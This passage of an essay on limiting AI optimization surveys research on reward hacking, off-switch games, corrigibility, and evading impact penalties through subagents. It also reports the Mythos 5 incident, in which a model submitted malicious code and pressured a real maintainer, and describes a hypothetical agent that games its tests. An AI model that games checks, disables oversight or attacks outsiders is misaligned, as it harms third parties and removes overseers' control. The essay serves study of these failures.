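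The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad models with a tiny divergence exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also tested two reward models on tens of thousands of sampled texts and searched for texts that would score unusually high. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The best text their search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13, and doing so would add less than 0.03 to the average reward.

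That result is only mildly reassuring, because other researchers had already found in experiments that too much optimization made language models worse, even though reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related in practice, as in Gans's example, where the output with the largest error is also the worst.

Satisficing doesn't avoid the problem either. Kwa and colleagues considered an AI that picks at random among all responses that score above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose *q* shrinks as the threshold rises. If errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and unrelated to true value, a very high threshold selects almost entirely for error. Average true value then falls back to what it was with no threshold, so the extra search is wasted but does no harm.

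One remedy is to cap the reward, but this can introduce another mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. If its reward for profit is capped in both directions, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Limiting the largest change

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead. They replace KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which has an adjustable order α. At an order of 1, the two are the same. Higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a large factor, which are the ones that the trick with rare errors depends on. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. (The class doesn't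 include tails as heavy as those in the example above.)

When the order is infinite, the divergence depends only on the largest proportional increase in any response's probability. Limiting the divergence therefore limits how many times more likely any response can become, which is the quantilizer's rule. Research that began with idealized agents and research that began with the practical training of language models thus lead to the same design.

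Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model using a reward model's scores, which they made heavy-tailed by raising each score to a power of up to 10. They judged the results with a stronger reward model. With the KL penalty, the score used in training generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Higher-order penalties made the two scores move together more closely. The heavy tails were artificial, though, and a second reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. The theorem limits how much the proxy can be inflated, but it doesn't guarantee that true value will improve either.

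A simpler method, *best-of-n*, gives much the same protection. The AI draws *n* responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Each response has only *n* chances to come up, so it can be at most *n* times as likely as under the reference model, and expected hidden harm can rise by at most a factor of *n*. With Gans's figures, the best of five responses has an average true value of 0.84, while the best of a hundred has 0.47.

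### Does a safe level of search exist?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much designers would have to tell a highly capable AI about their preferences for it to maximize its objective safely. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

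Their theorem compares two kinds of ignorance. An AI that acts without knowing anything about the world or about people's preferences is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An AI that knows the world perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary objective can rearrange everything and destroy most of what people value. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. To stay above the threshold, designers must supply at least this many bits of information about their preferences:

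bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the highest average chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, and *d* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximizing an arbitrary objective. The formula divides by *p* because any single safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designers need to describe a long list of alternatives.

For example, suppose that outcomes have values between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01. Then *d* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designers must supply 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, a large but conceivable number. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might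 take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, though nobody has measured either number for a real system.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. In its setting, the designers fix the objective before the AI learns about its environment, and the objective depends only on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about. The AI then maximizes this objective with full knowledge of the environment. Knowing which outcomes are possible gives no information about which ones people want, and knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

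The assumption that values are unrelated is the hardest to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes that share a value, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a capable AI could almost always reach some part of a very broad group, *p* would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink to a few bits. How far the result applies to real AIs therefore depends largely on how well they generalize from what people have told them.

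Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They penalize the AI for departing from the harmless behavior of an ignorant AI, measured by the same KL divergence that developers use for language models. However little information the designers supply, there is some objective and some penalty strength at which the AI does better than the ignorant one. So limiting the search can make a dangerous objective useful. But the theorem doesn't identify the objective or the right penalty, and the improvement may be tiny.

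*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, measures catastrophe against what would have happened with no AI. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below that baseline, while a full catastrophe undoes everything that makes the world suit people better than an arbitrary one would. In the computer game Minecraft, for instance, an AI that had to help build a city might leave a world of random blocks or nothing but air. This definition can distinguish a bad result from a disastrous one, which a comparison with the best possible result can't do.

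### Can anyone find the limit in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know beforehand how much optimization is too much. A model has limited capacity, trains on limited data, and stops training before it reaches the best solution, so even a perfect objective would produce a model that departs somewhat from it, and real objectives are imperfect. Developers often overlook this and assume that a trained model does what its objective rewards. Whether more optimization helps or harms depends on the mathematical form of the gap between what developers intend and what the model does, and nobody knows that form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* therefore concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because optimizing past the point where it becomes harmful could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

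This is compatible with Goldilocks' Law, which proves that a good level of search exists but doesn't locate it. But the argument that a breaking point exists is weaker than the argument that its location is uncertain. Under the favorable conditions that Kwa and colleagues describe, more optimization keeps helping. Maier and colleagues consider such conditions narrow and unlikely to hold, which is plausible but unproven. Their argument also implies that the limit is hard to set. Without an estimate of the breaking point, developers can only stop well short of where they fear it might be, and so give up benefits of unknown size.

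Developers could instead increase optimization gradually and stop when results get worse, much as Scott advised planners to take a step and then look around. Zhang and colleagues could see their model's performance collapse because they had a better judge than the reward model used in training. Developers would need such a judge for every task, including tasks that people can't evaluate well. The approach also works only if the damage appears gradually. *Embedded Agency* warns that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law is especially hard to observe while optimization is weak. An adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and an adversary that arises from the AI's own search won't exist until that search is powerful enough.

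## When should an AI leave the decision to people?

If nobody can find a safe level of optimization in advance, people need to be able to overrule an AI that goes too far. Scott's fourth rule adds a more hopeful reason to listen to people, who may know how to improve the plan. But people also make mistakes, and an AI that always defers to them will carry out their mistakes. Designers therefore have to decide when the AI should act on its own estimate and when it should accept someone else's.

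### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single choice. A robot is considering an action, and a person can switch it off. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to let it go ahead. As in other assistance games, the robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether this action would be.

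Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. Then

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring to a perfectly informed person = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. This is the same kind of gain as the option value in the forest example.

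The gain depends on the person having a reason to press the switch. If a loose wire switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a loose wire. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whichever way the action would turn out, then

deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

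This is better than acting at once only when *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who would err too often, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

### Why confidence removes the incentive

The same arithmetic works for other levels of confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least ½, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only if *e*, the person's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

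| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

*p* is the robot's own estimate, so it can be wrong. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of actions that turn out well 60% of the time, and that the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. The actual values are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring. Overconfidence therefore gives a robot less reason to accept correction when it needs it most.

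Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar result for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much each extra unit of value raises the chance that the person allows the action. The last term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it for no reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

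Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot unsure of everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot misunderstands people

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses a person's orders to infer what the person wants, and may then disobey. They proved that blind obedience is best only if the person's orders are always right. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of the person does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway.

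That is good news if the model is accurate. But when the researchers left out some of the things the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations made it more obedient.

Suppose a cleaning robot assumes that people care only about dust and time, and would always rather save time. Someone tells it to take the slow route around a vase. Both routes remove the same dust, so none of the goals the robot considers possible would explain the order. It treats the order as a mistake and takes the faster route, breaking the vase.

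*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the same point about shutdown. If a programmer describes the possible goals incorrectly, a robot can lose its incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game.) The cleaning robot may be unsure how to weigh dust against time and still be certain that the short route is good, because every weighting favors that route. This robot is on the bottom row of the table above.

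The planners Scott describes left much of what farmers and villagers knew out of their plans, then mistook the resulting objections for ignorance. An AI with an incomplete list of human goals has the same reason to dismiss objections from people who could tell it which goals are missing.

As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues suggest checking how a robot responds to its first order. A robot that adopts whichever goal best explains its orders can be expected to follow almost any first order. If it would refuse, its list of goals is probably missing something, and it should obey for now. The robot thus treats disagreement as evidence against its own model, which is close to what Scott wanted from planners.

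Even a complete list of goals may not be enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes cases in which a person's action fits two goals equally well. Suppose a man who wants only the kitchen cleaned carries a bucket there. If he had wanted the kitchen, bathroom and hall cleaned, he might have started in any of the three. A robot that began by considering both goals equally likely will become 75% sure that he wants only the kitchen cleaned. If it began 90% sure that he wanted all three rooms cleaned, it will still be 75% sure of that mistaken belief, even though he acted sensibly.

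Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, raised a more basic objection, "the problem of fully updated deference", on the website Arbital. An uncertain AI defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything it can, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer. If its conclusions are still wrong, people can no longer correct it by appealing to its uncertainty.

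An AI might not wait until then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI could learn about the person's wishes in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. In the first example, deferring to a person with a 10% error rate is worth 5. If the robot could study the person's messages and predict their wishes with a 5% error rate, acting on its own prediction would be worth 5.5.

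A person can also lack information that the AI has, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines this case. Surprisingly, giving the person more information can make the AI defer to them less, because the AI's choice to ask also gives the person information.

### Ranking deference above the task

Carey argued that an AI should obey shutdown commands even if its model of what people want contains errors. Its obedience might depend instead on a weaker assumption, for example that one small piece of software, which engineers have verified, works correctly.

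*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) aims to make an AI *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The paper gives the AI five separate goals instead of relying on the AI's uncertainty. In descending order of importance, the AI should wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid changing what it could achieve later, and do its task. The fourth goal is a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) for an AI that can't observe everything.

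The ranking comes from weights. Suppose deference has a weight of 100, the task has a weight of 1, and the task's results range from −10 to +10. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from +1 to −1, which reduces the total by 200 points. The task can make up at most 20. If the other weights are also far enough apart, the AI waits for approval even when it is certain that its action is good. Nayebi proves this for a single decision, whatever the AI and the person can each observe.

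The scores that a real AI learns will contain errors, so Nayebi also proves a version that allows for them:

chance of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × total error

The AI fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible action. Each Δ is a safety margin, the number of points the AI would still lose by a violation even if every lower goal favored it. The total error is four times the error in the learned scores plus the error in planning. With margins of 10, 50 and 5 points and a total error of 0.1, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%.

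The guarantee for a series of decisions is much weaker. It holds only if every margin is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on the future and M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can contribute. The margin against irreversible actions is smaller than the weight on the fourth goal, and M is more than four times that weight because the three goals above it weigh more. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the AI must value a result one step away at less than a ninth of a result now. Such an AI can hardly plan ahead, so people would have to supply the foresight, as they do in MONA's step-by-step approval. Even then, the limit on failure over five decisions is more than 7,000 times the limit for one, so it guarantees nothing unless the errors are tiny.

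Nayebi's definition of truthfulness also leaves a gap. An AI fully satisfies it if every sentence it says is true, so it could tell the family that the short route saves two minutes without mentioning the vase. The person would still make the final decision, but based on what the AI chose to report. The reversibility check might catch the plan, but only if one of its auxiliary goals involves vases.

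Nayebi also proves that accepting correction doesn't make an AI beneficial. The guarantee that people will be no worse off on average assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops every action they should expect to do more harm than a shutdown would. Without that vigilance, the results may still be good, but the proof no longer guarantees it. If the overseer approves every request without looking, the action in the first example is still worth 2, no more than if the robot had never asked.

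The design also has to survive tampering. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules. For example, an attacker could make an agent misbehave only if some other program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether a program will finish. But it is feasible to check what an agent will do over a limited number of steps.

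These proofs answer the objection about confidence better than the off-switch game does, because the AI doesn't have to doubt itself to wait. But they depend instead on the accuracy of the five scores and the attention of the overseer. Nayebi says that the suggested measures of honesty and impact work for short chats, but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

### Do people still have insight to add?

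Scott assumed that the people who join a project have, or will acquire, knowledge that its planners lack. Whether this is true when the planner is an AI is partly an empirical question. If people usually make worse decisions than the AI, deferring to them will make the results worse, so there would need to be some other reason to do it.

The largest review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

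In one experiment, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Across the experiments, combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

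Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. This modestly supports Scott, since improving a design is more like creating something than like approving it. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI was much weaker.

A newer test covers the ability to judge from experience which research is worth doing, a skill that looks a lot like mētis. TASTE, a benchmark from the AI company Anthropic, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Experienced researchers supplied the answers, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time, so people's judgment is an imperfect guide here too.

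TASTE can't show whether an AI has better judgment than the researchers, though, because it scores a model by its agreement with people. A model that judged research better than they do would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. To test whether an AI's judgment is better, researchers need to look at results, for instance by giving an AI and a group of experts the same problem and computing budget and comparing what they discover.

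### Skill, circumstances and the right to decide

Skill is only one reason to leave a decision to someone. Suppose an AI recommends an operation to a pianist with a painful hand. It may predict the chance of success better than she or her surgeon can. But she may know something that isn't in her medical records, such as that she would rather live with the pain than risk losing fine control of her fingers. And even if the AI knows this too and correctly predicts that she will regret refusing the operation, she still has the right to refuse it.

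Different reasons for deferring to people lead to different designs. If the reason is people's *skill*, designers should measure whether people or the AI do each task better, and measure again as AI improves. A rule that people must always make the final decision would worsen results on any task where the AI had become the better judge.

If the reason for leaving a decision to people is that they know their own circumstances and wishes, the AI needs to ask them. A cleaner with little skill may still be the only one who knows that the baby is asleep. A new model doesn't make this knowledge obsolete, but an AI with access to someone's messages, cameras and medical records could acquire much of it. Once the AI has the information, this reason for leaving the final decision to the person no longer applies.

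A person's *right to decide* remains even then. It doesn't depend on the person being better informed or more skillful, so the AI's confidence doesn't affect it. The off-switch game can't account for this right, because its robot overrules the person whenever it expects a better result. Objectives that maximize people's power don't protect the right either, since a robot may disable its own off switch if it considers its help valuable enough. A fixed ranking like Nayebi's comes closer to protecting it, if the AI waits for the person who is entitled to decide. For example, the pianist may decide about her own hand but not her neighbor's, and the toddler has no right to stop the car.

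Scott's rule relies mainly on people's skill and local knowledge. The argument from skill gets weaker in any field where AI overtakes people. The argument from local knowledge is stronger, because even a very clever AI can't take account of the peasants' fodder if it was never told about it. Scott also cared about the responsibility that an institution gives its members, and this argument doesn't depend on whether people outperform machines.

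### A veto or a share in the design

The off switch lets people veto the AI's plan, but the AI still writes it. Scott wanted people to have a larger role. He expected them to improve a plan, and he thought a good institution lets its members reshape it.

Suppose an AI proposes a garden that a family values at 2, compared with 0 for leaving the yard alone. The family would value a garden with a vegetable patch at 8, but the AI hasn't thought of one. They can get 8 if they can redraw the plan, but at most 2 if they can only veto it. Having only a veto also lets the AI set the agenda. If it has some other reason to favor a particular garden, it only has to make that garden slightly better for the family than leaving the yard alone.

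Asking for approval at every step still limits people if they can only answer yes or no. In the setup Milli and colleagues studied, the person can order any available action, but the robot treats the order as evidence about what the person wants and then decides for itself what to do. The person can't change the robot's rules, whereas in common law, as Scott describes it, a judge's new interpretation becomes part of the law.

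Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is an example of the veto. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company's models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not set their own goals, gain extra access, hide their actions from human auditors or keep working after their authorization ends. Neither the businesses that deploy the models nor their users can switch off these requirements.

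Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft's draft code requires a model to fail a task it can't finish without breaking a rule. Like Nayebi's ranking, the code puts human control above the task, but without a proof. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. The company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives can't ensure alignment by themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*.

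InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a more specific planned test, which checks whether a model can stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps it has already completed. A model that passes leaves that decision to a person, which is sensible because an undo command can easily erase someone else's work.

Another test checks whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Refusing goes beyond giving the user a veto. The user's right to decide doesn't easily justify it, since people often exercise that right by asking someone they trust to choose. A better justification is Scott's concern that institutions should develop people's skill and sense of responsibility. It is debatable whether an AI company should insist on this when the user doesn't want it.

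The public had some say in writing the code. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft held focus groups and then invited comments for six weeks. Microsoft's questions included how to instill the right values in its models and which parts of the draft were too vague to evaluate. The company planned to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 and use it in developing models from 2027. The public can therefore influence the design, but Microsoft decides which suggestions to adopt. People who use the models later can customize them only within the limits set by the code and by the business that deployed the model.

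## Can advice for human judgment be turned into a formula?

Nayebi's ranked goals, like the impact penalties, turn advice about caution into numbers that an AI can calculate. Scott addressed his advice to people, who would have to decide what counted as a small step in a particular village or forest. An impact penalty needs a definition of impact, which will inevitably simplify something complicated, much as the foresters' tables did. On this view, a formula for caution is another example of high modernism, and an optimizer will deliver whatever the formula counts as caution and neglect the rest.

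Even simple measures of caution can be met without serving their purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic advised developers not to judge a model's safety only by how often it refuses. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refused every question about suicide could score well on such a test while failing to direct anyone to help. This can happen even when the model isn't searching for a way around the measure, and an AI that does search for one can defeat the measure's purpose much more thoroughly.

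### How a helper escapes the penalty

Stuart Armstrong, who imagined the bucket beside the pool, argued that an AI could do this by building a subagent, a second machine that acts on its behalf. His argument applies to penalties such as attainable utility preservation (AUP), which compares what the AI could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing.

Suppose again that a robot could score 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals. It builds a helper whose only goal is clean floors, with no penalty of its own. Once running, the helper keeps working whether or not the robot does anything. Anything it breaks would break even if the robot stood still, so the robot gets no penalty for the damage.

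The penalty might still apply when the robot switches the helper on, because the helper affects what the robot could achieve from then on. If the helper obeyed orders, the robot's scores might rise to 30, 30 and 60, for a penalty of λ × 80/40 = 2λ. If the helper kept all the tools for itself, the scores might fall to 4, 4 and 8, for a penalty of 0.6λ. The robot can avoid both penalties by designing a helper that assists it a little and obstructs it a little, so that the robot's scores stay at 10, 10 and 20. The penalty is then zero, even though the helper is free to act in the house with no caution at all.

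If someone promised to leave a house undisturbed and then hired a demolition crew, anyone would see that they had broken the promise. The formula misses this kind of evasion because it measures only what the robot itself could do. Designers could forbid helpers, but they would first have to define "helper." A second robot clearly counts, but the AI could also schedule a program to run overnight or hire a contractor by email. A ban broad enough to cover all of these would rule out a lot of ordinary work.

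The argument is a thought experiment, and it requires an AI that can predict very precisely how a helper will affect the AI's own scores. But AUP's success in the gridworlds where Turner and colleagues tested it is not evidence against the argument, because those gridworlds contained nothing the AI could use to build a helper.

### Machine learning as a new high modernism

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, treat machine learning as high modernism's successor. Bureaucracies and learning algorithms both sort people into categories and then act on those categories, but the algorithms discard much less information. Beckmann's assistants used five colors of nail to sort trees by size, while Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and reassigns them as they watch. Scott's complaint that planners used crude categories therefore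 applies less to learning algorithms.

Machine learning makes it harder for people to see the categories they are put in. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely refused credit to whole neighborhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could tell. Lenders later switched to scoring individuals, and some now use machine learning on signals as faint as the average battery level of the applicant's phone. Borrowers can hardly contest a category they don't know exists. Someone still chooses what the algorithm maximizes, but the public can't see that person either. Farrell and Fourcade write that the trouble under high modernism was that planners largely ignored what the public thought, not that the public failed to notice the planners' mistakes.

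They are writing about lenders and online platforms, but the same trade-off arises when designers try to make an AI cautious. A handwritten impact penalty is crude, but anyone can read it and ask why it leaves out the vase. A model that learns caution from examples may draw much finer distinctions, but nobody can read those distinctions in the model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", applies the comparison to alignment researchers themselves. Some of them fear that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong goal would destroy nearly everything of value, so they are tempted to demand an exactly right goal and tight control over who sets it. But people's values also differ slightly from one another, so the same reasoning would make each person a danger to everyone else, and even to their own past self after a book changed their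 mind. Carlsmith warns that attempts at control often go wrong when people give in to abstraction and neglect something messier, and he mentions high modernism in passing as an example. Designers who discover that every formula leaves something out may be similarly tempted to look for a perfect one.

### Teaching caution with written principles

One reply to the objection is that models can learn caution without a formula, from examples and written advice, much as people do. Whether this can work depends on what kind of knowledge caution is. Li distinguishes *operational* mētis, such as knowing how a particular computer system tends to fail, from *constitutive* mētis, which is lost as soon as someone tries to formalize it. His example of constitutive mētis is an oncologist planning treatment with a patient whose family disagrees about it. The patient's wishes form during the conversation,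 so nobody could have written them down beforehand.

Li thinks AI can gradually absorb operational mētis but not constitutive mētis. He argues this from social theory rather than experiments, but the distinction is useful. Much of the caution an agent needs, such as checking for a backup before deleting a file, looks operational, and a model could plausibly learn it from enough examples. It couldn't learn from examples how much risk a particular family would accept, so it would have to ask.

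Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is the best-known attempt to teach a model this way. It describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons, but it mostly explains the reasons for its guidance, in the hope that a model that understands them will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. Some of the advice resembles Scott's. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid drastic or irreversible actions, and says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

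To turn the constitution into behavior, Anthropic starts with a network that has learned to predict text, then trains it further on documents and on examples of an AI handling conversations and tasks well. Claude models produce some of this material by using the constitution to write relevant conversations and good answers and to rank possible answers. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

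Training therefore turns the advice back into a formula. It optimizes for the rankings, which are a proxy for the constitution, itself a proxy for good judgment. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, so a model could learn to give cautious answers to questions about caution but push ahead anyway when it has work to finish.

### The Mythos 5 incident

Something like this seems to have happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, tested whether Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An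 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of the 43 test runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and added information to its summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

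After the researchers added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but even after 16 it attacked in every run. When they also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The prohibition prevented far more attacks than the 16 pieces of information, from which the model could have drawn the same conclusion. This is a difficulty for a method that relies on judgment rather than rules.

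The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it would infer that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favors finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to confirm it.

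In its constitution, Anthropic warns against almost exactly this mistake. It asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning when a task runs into an obstacle, and to be especially careful about concluding that a situation isn't real. Outsiders don't know how heavily that passage figured in Mythos 5's training, so the incident isn't a clean test of the constitution. But the model could clearly state the principle when asked, and it still didn't act on it. Scott's mētis is a practical skill, which a ship's pilot can lack even if they can recite the rule about sandbanks.

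An impact penalty might not have worked any better. If an AI estimates its impact from its own beliefs, and it believes the maintainer is simulated, it will count the attack as nearly harmless. The penalty would also give the AI another reason to decide that the maintainer is simulated.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. In the replays, five of the six other models that the researchers compared with it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios:

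| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
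| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and usually gave the right reason for holding back, which is what better training would produce. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models behaved well because of better training or because they thought someone was checking.

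The OpenAI figures are even harder to interpret. Attacks became more common with each newer model, but GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mainly because attacking looked impractical, so its score of zero is weak evidence of caution.

The results are consistent with models learning caution from principles, as Opus 5 and its successors may have done. But they also show that interviewing a model can't establish whether it has learned caution. Monitoring the model's reasoning isn't fully reliable either, because if the model wrongly concludes that its target is simulated, its reasoning can make an attack look innocent to the monitor too.

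### Rules for developers instead

Another reply is that Scott wrote his rules for planners, and the planners here are the AI companies. A company can give a new model to a few users, watch what happens, and then widen access or withdraw the model. People decide what counts as a small step, so nobody has to turn the rule about taking small steps into a term in an AI's score.

The Mythos models are an example. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure in April 2026, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for a limited group of approved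 American organizations.

A company can recall a model that runs on its own computers, and a government can make it do so. But once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it can't recall the copies. Even when a recall is possible, it only stops further damage and can't retrieve a secret the model has already leaked.

| | Whom it binds | Who observes the result | Who can stop it |
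|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | The AI, through its score | The AI, which calculates its own impact | People, if the AI leaves its off switch alone |
| Written principles | The AI, through its training | People and monitors who check its actions and reasoning | People, under the same condition |
| Staged release | The developer | The developer's staff, early users, and any outside evaluators it admits | The developer or a government |

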